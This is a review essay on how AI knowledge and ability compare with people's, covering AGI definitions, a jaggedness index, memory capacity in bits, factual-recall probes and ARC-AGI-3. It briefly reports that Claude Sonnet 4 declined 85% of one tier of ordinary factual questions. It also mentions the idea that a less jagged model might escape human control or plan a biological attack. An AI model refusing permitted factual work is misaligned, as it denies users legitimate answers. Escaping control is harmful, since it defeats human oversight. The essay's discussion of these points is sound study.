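*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of ability testing to divide human cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, and it defines an AGI as a system that scores 100%. General knowledge is one of the ten areas, so it counts for at most a tenth of the score. It covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, but only things that most well-educated people have come across.

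GPT-4 scored 8% out of a possible 10% for general knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 9%. Their total scores were 27% and 57%, so knowledge accounted for only one of the 30 percentage points GPT-5 gained. This is partly because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the combined knowledge of all educated people. A model with a hundred times the knowledge of any professor would get the same 10% as one with the knowledge that a good general education covers. We therefore cannot tell from this score whether B1 is true.

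Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that simply averaging the ten areas can let excellence in one hide a complete absence of another. If we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's total would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable.

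*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses these results to assess a strong claim about AGI whose standard is a well-educated adult. It finds that the systems don't meet that standard, because they would have to match such an adult in every area, not just those that depend on knowledge.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets one of the lowest standards for AGI and one of the highest for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It uses "AGI" for a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, though the researchers expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks already. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity.

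They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire research field, who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably do better than this group and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. People also become more capable as their tools and education improve, so human performance is "a moving target" unless the baseline has a date.

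The model from the 100 fields passes this test for AGI, with 60% against the median person's 10%, but fails the test for superintelligence. A model that equalled the best specialist in every field, without surpassing any of them, would fall between the two. People could say that each of these systems knows more than any person. Forecasters and lawmakers who compare AI with "humans" face the same ambiguity.

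### Jaggedness and how to measure it

Unlike the imaginary model, real models are not equally good at everything. Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The phrase "jagged intelligence" apparently comes from Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). In a 2023 study of office workers who used AI, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that people could not judge whether AI could do a task by how difficult the task seemed. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says that the systematic study of jaggedness is still at an early stage.

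Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index for it. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and a z-score of −1 means that it is one below. They then clip the z-scores, replacing anything above a limit C with C and anything below −C with −C, so that one task at which the model is vastly superhuman doesn't swamp the others. They suggest C = 3:

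z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With N tasks, and with m as the mean of the clipped scores, the formula is:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ − m)² )

J is 0 if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

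They work through an example with two of Google's own models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a hard 15-question American mathematics competition for school pupils, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
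| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

None of these scores needs clipping. The mean z-score rises from 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.38 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the jaggedness index falls from 1.50 to 0.91, a drop of about 0.60. The newer model is therefore better relative to people and less jagged. Most of the change comes from the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the bottom 16% of people and Gemini 3 Pro was above average.

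Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J also depends on which tasks researchers choose. If they added three more mathematics tests with the same result as the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would fall from 1.50 to 1.20, even though the model had not changed.

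The two tests also have different human baselines. The mathematics baseline comes from people whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the puzzle baseline represents average people. Ordinary adults would do very badly on AIME, so compared with them both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. This would raise the indices from 1.50 and 0.91 to about 2.01 and 1.26, so a good part of the result depends on who took the mathematics test.

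Clipping also has a drawback. Once a model reaches the limit on a task, further improvement there doesn't change the index, so a model could pull further ahead of people in mathematics without appearing more jagged. The paper concedes that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th, or using a measure based on medians, which extreme scores affect much less.

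A low index is not necessarily good. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged model might be less likely to escape human control, because it would need people to make up for its weaknesses. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, and a smoother model is more likely to have all three. But a model that is brilliant at coding and lacks common sense could cause accidents. Morris and colleagues present these as possibilities for others to test.

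The causes of a large model's jagged competence are hard to find because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* avoids this problem by using an artificial task with two known parts. The first part calculates five sums from a board of records. The second uses one of those sums and information from earlier boards to set the odds for what comes next. Small networks trained only on the second part also learned the first, but unevenly, and this explained some of their failures on the second. A model might likewise do a job well most of the time but fail on particular cases because it has only partly learned something the job depends on.

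### People are uneven too

No one is equally good at everything, so it may seem unfair to single out models for being uneven. Morris and colleagues agree that individual people are jagged in this sense, so they compare models with groups of people instead. A group is also better at some things than at others, and they count a model as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the group. A model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from the typical human one.

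This answers the charge of a double standard, but the index then measures how unusual a model is rather than how uneven it is. Averaging also cancels out people's specialities. The specialists' average score is 10.8% in each of the 100 fields, a flat profile that none of them has. Measured against that average, each specialist has a jaggedness index of about 0.31. The model's index is 0 because it is at the upper limit in every field. Researchers would have to calculate the index for many individuals as well to show that real models are more uneven than real people, but the worked example includes only models.

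Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that humanity as a whole is specialised and that we overlook this because we judge ability by human standards. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest of us. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

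If they are right, the human pattern is no more natural than any other, and calling a model jagged reflects our expectations as much as the model's abilities. But we are still used to the human pattern. When a person does brilliantly in a mathematics competition, we expect them to cope with simple visual puzzles, and when someone fails at the easy parts of a subject, we reasonably doubt that they know the hard parts. Anyone who accepts F2 applies these expectations to models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% of the competitors in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles, so the expectations would have been misleading for that model.

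## How much factual knowledge models hold

In the example of the 100 fields, we assumed that the model could answer 60% of the questions in each. Researchers find out how much a real model knows either by estimating how much information its parameters can hold or by asking it many questions. Asking questions is more informative, though the estimates produce more dramatic comparisons with people.

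The estimates are in bits, each of which records the answer to one yes-or-no question. The more alternatives a fact rules out, the more bits it takes to store. If a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies of them. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A random draw decided each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the employer determined the city of work. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, each person's details come to about 47 bits:

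log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47

Because the details were random, a model could not guess them from anything else it knew. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models on only such biographies, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model had to store to predict the details as accurately as it did. They found about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people. Models trained this way can also answer questions such as when Anya was born, so they do more than recite the text.

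For a model to store 2 bits per parameter, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, it stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Marking the useful text, as if every Wikipedia paragraph began with "wikipedia.org", raised this to half. Real training text contains plenty of junk and many facts that appear only a few times, so real models probably store well under 2 bits of fact per parameter.

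Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Those sources contain about 20.5 billion words, and the model could store 14 billion bits. The estimate therefore holds only if each word adds less than about 0.7 bits of new factual information on average, which they believe but did not measure.

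*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. (This is not the Morris who introduced the Levels of AGI.) The researchers trained models on random sequences of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read. Such sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. A computer can use the model to compress a memorised sequence into a shorter code, and the number of bits saved shows how much the model remembers. The researchers gave the models more and more sequences until the total number of bits saved stopped rising, and they calculated the figure from that maximum.

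The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about people, while Morris and colleagues counted anything a model retained from its training text, including random tokens. A model can fill its capacity with such tokens without learning anything about the world.

When trained on ordinary text, models memorised details until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead. The training text can far exceed that capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text.

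### Two thousand times a person's memory

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer measured what people retain instead of guessing from the anatomy of the brain. He used experiments in which people read passages, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took tests on them. They retained about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to a billion bits or somewhat more.

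Dividing a large model's capacity by this figure gives a ratio in the thousands. For a model with a trillion parameters:

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits

(2 × 10¹²) / 10⁹ = 2,000

The ratio is 3,600 at 3.6 bits per parameter and 1,000 at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for facts that appear only 100 times. The second ratio happens to match Hinton's "thousand times".

The calculation divides a model's capacity by the amount a person actually remembers. Landauer made this distinction in the title of his 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. If we compare capacities instead, the brain's is larger. Merkle cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between brain cells. Even at one bit per synapse, the brain could hold 5 to 500 times as much as the model. Merkle distrusts such figures too, because the brain is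 highly redundant and nobody knows how many of its synapses contribute to memory.

The ratio also leaves out most of what people learn. Landauer's tests covered remembered passages and pictures, but not skills such as riding a bicycle or hearing that an engine needs oil. A model's parameters must also hold its grammar and programming skills, which leaves less room for facts. Counting bits ignores importance, so Jones's tape-measure readings count as much as chemistry.

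We also do not know how large the leading models are, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their parameter counts. The figure of a trillion is just a round number chosen for convenience.

### Fewer connections, more text

Hinton uses similar numbers to argue that models learn better than brains. In the 60 Minutes interview, published as CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Because the chatbots still held far more knowledge, he thought they probably had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

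Marcus replied that connections in the brain and in models are too different to compare. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a connection joins, but models have nothing similar. Many of the brain's connections also presumably serve sight, balance and movement, and a brain that used few of its connections for facts would know few facts, however well it learned. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* treats the same comparison as a puzzle, because the brain seems to have far more capacity than any model yet remembers far fewer raw facts.

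Even if the connections were comparable, another explanation is that models see vastly more text than people do. The 15 trillion tokens in the example above are about 11 trillion words, which would take the nonstop reader more than 80,000 years, compared with more than two thousand for GPT-3's training text. A student who has read a thousand books will usually know more than one who has read ten, but she doesn't necessarily have a better memory.

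Hinton's numbers suggest that models store more knowledge per connection than people do, but people seem to learn much more from the same amount of text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store facts at the full rate, while most people can remember where a new colleague used to work after hearing it once or twice.

Hinton answered this in 2023, telling MIT Technology Review that we should compare an adult with an already trained model, which learns new tasks very quickly. This is a fair point about learning tasks. But a model's connections do not change when it learns from a few examples in its prompt, so this ability is not evidence of a better way of getting knowledge into them.

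In a February 2026 StarTalk interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton also said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to adjust its connections. He may still be right that the models' method is better, but we can judge the brain's method only by its results, which it achieves with far less text than the models use.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Asking models questions avoids most of these difficulties. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model has to store because it cannot work them out. A model that has learned arithmetic can multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but it cannot deduce that Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014.

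Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, using six models of increasing strength. A question that the weakest model answered correctly went into the first tier, one that only the second-weakest and stronger models could answer went into the second, and so on. Questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions but could rarely produce hard ones, so Li took most of those from public databases. Many ask when a bridge or museum opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with their work.

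Li then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 5 points for each doubling. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Other researchers had proposed a "Densing Law", according to which models need half as many parameters for the same ability every three and a half months or so. If this applied to rare facts, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Li did the same calculation for other benchmarks,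 using scores that developers had published:

| Benchmark | What it mostly tests | Models | Monthly gain at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Rare facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | School and university exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
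| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |

A model of fixed size therefore gained about 24 points a year on graduate science questions, while its recall of rare facts hardly changed. Li's explanation is that developers can find more compact ways to store a procedure, because one method solves many problems, but each unrelated fact takes up its own space. On this view, knowledge and skill are separate resources that share the same parameters. Results for OpenAI's "Pro" models, which do more reasoning, are consistent with this view. Three of the four scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions, and the fourth, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 5.5 points higher.

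This counts against B2, the premise that whoever knows more can do more. Two models can know about the same number of rare facts and differ greatly in what they can do. But rare facts are only one kind of knowledge. The newer models may have learned more about, for example, the methods of chemistry, which would improve their GPQA scores without helping them recall when a bridge was built. Developers may also have prepared their models for well-known benchmarks like GPQA. And even if knowledge and competence are separate, they can grow together, since larger models usually have more of both.

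An AI agent produced the first version of Li's paper, including its code and data, in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code did not score answers as the paper described, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they don't trust either. Li agreed that the method could not reliably measure the size of closed models, and the revised paper gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. At 2 bits per parameter, the ratio to human memory would be between 3,000 and 30,000.

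The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis using both scoring methods and adjusting for each model's developer and family, and the monthly change always stayed close to zero.

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on the revised test, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Li gives no human score, but hardly anyone could give the research areas of hundreds of little-known computer scientists and the dates of hundreds of bridges, museums and journals. If we count right answers to a fixed list, this is good evidence for B1. However, the list favours models because, by design, some model had already correctly answered every question in the first six tiers. GPT-5.5's score does not measure the share of all recorded facts it knows.

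A low score can also understate a model's knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, far below the 72.6% of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Li thinks this higher refusal rate explains most of the gap in scores.

Models mostly know facts that people have written about often. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%. They do unusually well on the founding years of academic journals, perhaps because every citation of an article mentions the journal and a date. They do much worse on the founding dates of towns, which may appear only in the history section of the town's Wikipedia page.

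### Exams for experts

Li's questions test little besides recall, but the best-known comparisons with human experts use harder exams that also require reasoning. David Rein and colleagues introduced one of these, GPQA, in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would have given 25%. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the people from other fields and far below the specialists.

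Researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the best questions. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who scored about 70% on it. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%. Unlike the model in the 100 fields, Gemini 3 Pro therefore beats specialists on exam questions in their own fields, at least in these three sciences. But the questions are multiple-choice, and a biologist knows many things about her own laboratory that no exam would cover.

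Humanity's Last Exam covers many more disciplines, from mathematics to classics. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, by Long Phan and colleagues, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Scores at launch were low partly because the organisers had kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, but the improvement in less than two years is still very large.

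The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They finished in the same order for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual recall.

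Phan and colleagues gave no human score for the full exam. A classicist could answer some of the questions on ancient languages but almost none on algebra. A large enough team of specialists might do very well.

### Recall and search

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights, without search or documents. Li's test and the estimates in bits both measure this. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so it may have looked things up or run calculations. That score measures what the whole system can answer, which may be what a user cares about, but not how much the model itself knows.

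People can also look up much more than they know. Anyone with a search engine can find out when a museum opened in about a minute, so when both can search, a model's advantage on such facts is mostly speed. Search helps much less when a question requires an understanding of the field. People from outside the field scored 34% on GPQA, and they could not answer most of the chemistry questions even with most of the world's published chemistry available to them.

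A patient person with a search engine would probably beat all the models Li tested on the most obscure facts. The best models correctly answered only 22% to 28% of the 200 seventh-tier questions from memory. The answers came from public databases, and finding them would take the person nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

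## Knowing facts and being able to use them

The best models can correctly answer more questions from a long list of obscure facts than any person could, so on that reading B1 is true. The argument from breadth also needs B2, the premise that whoever knows more can do more. Among people, B2 is a decent rule of thumb. Someone who knows a great deal about engines can usually repair one, because most people who know that much learned it by working on them. It is unusual for someone to have read every cookbook in the library but never cooked. A language model that has only learned to predict text is in much the same position as that person, though its later training on conversations and code is a little more like practice.

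### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as swim. He attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how is just knowing certain facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several of Gilbert Ryle's arguments. The simplest is that a stupid chess player could learn every truth about good play and still play badly. Another is a regress. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, we must first consider some relevant fact. We can also consider facts intelligently or stupidly, since a player may recall a maxim that fits her position or one that doesn't. To do that intelligently, she would first have to consider another fact, about which maxims to consider, and so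 on without end, so she would never make a move.

Ryle adapted a third argument from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this as one more fact but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More facts of the same kind won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

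Half a century later, Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing-how is, after all, a kind of knowing-that. They answered the regress by saying that only intentional actions require knowing-how. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she needn't decide to think about it, so the regress never starts. They also appealed to grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if there is some place where Mary knows she could find one. By analogy, "Mary knows how to swim" is true if there is some way of swimming that Mary knows she could use.

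Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way you could swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner could learn this from an instructor who points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and still drown. They reply that the beginner does not know this fact in the right way. To know how to swim, he has to think of the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", and not just as what the swimmer is doing.

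Many philosophers find this obscure. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick 2015) argues that it doesn't solve the problem. The paper also gives a case against another reply, that the beginner doesn't know of a way he could swim now because he could swim only after training. In it, Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown.

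The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify practical modes by comparing them to computer programs, which break a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. A recipe that begins "make a roux" works like a program only for a cook who can already make one.

This dispute matters little to B2, because on either view we can't infer from a model's score on factual questions that it can do the things the questions are about. Ryle holds that knowing facts, however many, never amounts to having an ability. Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing certain facts does amount to knowing how, but only for someone who grasps them practically, which a correct quiz answer doesn't show. They also allow that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she is unable to do herself.

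### Competence and performance

Inferring from a failure that someone lacks knowledge is equally risky. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, use "competence" for what speakers know about their language and "performance" for what they do with it on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but hardly anyone understands it at first hearing, because listeners run out of working memory even though they know the grammar. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped.

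In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, although those who study infants and animals depend on it. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats unsupported, as if surprised. They probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

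Fair tests can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair". Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition programs have labeled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but these answers are less absurd given that the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

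One failure survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. Sharper visual input or a less restricted way of answering would not have improved their results.

These programs are much older and narrower than today's language models, but the same reasoning applies. F2, the premise that failing at easy things shows a lack of real knowledge, is false for people, and there is no reason to expect it to be true for machines. Still, anyone who blames a model's failure on the test conditions should be able to show that changing those conditions makes the failure go away.

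### Potemkin understanding

Writing a haiku takes no muscles or eyesight, so a model that can define a haiku but can't write one is harder to excuse. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for failures of this kind.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, and an examiner can catch the mistake with one or two questions. They call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept in one of the ways people do could answer all of them correctly.

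Put formally, an interpretation f of a concept is a function that labels each possible example x as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model whose interpretation lies outside F could answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

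To test whether AI models can use the concepts they can define, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to judge whether examples fit a concept, produce examples under given constraints and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The test examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by doctoral students in economics and Reddit posts in which behavioural scientists had identified biases.

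The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong, and they misjudged just over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would have misjudged half (the paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance). Error rates for producing examples ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

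The study's main weakness is that it had no human control group. Its argument depends on people not failing in this way, and Mancoridis and colleagues support that assumption with selected examples, not measurements. The rhyming example is convincing, but plenty of students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel, and most people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one in correct metre. The 40% figure may partly reflect what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

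All seven models were released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are also old by the standards of this field. More recent experiments test for a related gap between what agents say they should do and what they do.

### Stating the right action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this "knowing-doing gap" with a row of imaginary slot machines, each with an unknown average payout. A sensible player scores each machine by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger for machines the player has rarely tried, then picks the machine with the highest score. The model writes out these scores before choosing. It counts as knowing what to do if its scores put the right machine first, and as doing it if it then picks that machine.

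*PaperGuide* (2026) used a version with three machines and 3,200 decisions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ranked the right machine first in 13.7% of decisions, and it picked that machine in 41.6% of those cases. Random picks would have matched its ranking a third of the time, so the model's correct reasoning had little influence on its choices. After further training, the same model picked the machine it had correctly ranked first 50.3% of the time.

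Larger models that reason at length before acting do much better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) includes tasks that a model can complete only by using an external tool. It takes the percentage of these tasks in which the model correctly judged that it needed the tool but didn't use it properly, and subtracts the percentage in which the model judged that it didn't need the tool but used it properly anyway. The difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, so that model failed to act on a correct judgment in at least 42% of the tasks. For the version trained to reason, the difference was 1.96 points. The paper's explanation is that reasoning turned correct judgments into tool calls, although two large percentages that nearly cancel out could also produce so small a difference.

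Holding back isn't always bad, though, since a patient might prefer a doctor who asks for more information before choosing a treatment. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on treatment decisions for cancer patients and found a gap of 3.1% to 9.1% between knowing the right treatment and committing to it. The gap often appeared when the guidelines allowed two or three treatments and the model listed a correct one but then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

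Many tests of agents that run simulated businesses compare the agent with an ideal manager who can see hidden facts, such as how much customers really want to buy. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that this comparison can't distinguish an agent that failed to notice a change in demand from one that noticed but ordered the wrong amount. The paper therefore compares the agent with a statistical reference that has only the information the agent has.

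Tools can close part of the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may write a correct algorithm for a problem but make mistakes when it works through the steps itself, because it loses track of values that change along the way. Similarly, most people can explain long multiplication, but few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. The model avoids these mistakes if it can run its algorithm as a program.

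The newest models are also better at applying what they know when something is wrong with the task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent has to work out how well an unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator, one experiment and the budget for four more. The simulator may leave out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. Any leading model could presumably explain this heat loss, but at default settings only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably when the simulator left out physics of this kind.

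### ARC-AGI-3

All these tests use subjects that models have read about. François Chollet, a French computer scientist, has long argued that such tests are poor measures of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

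Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games assume only very basic ideas, so wide reading helps little. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions among those who finished. An AI system's score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it needs.

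Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5, which did well on Li's test of rare facts, later scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.5 is a clear counterexample to B2, because it could recall more facts about bridges, museums and obscure computer scientists than anyone alive but could barely play games that ordinary people learn by playing.

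Then, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
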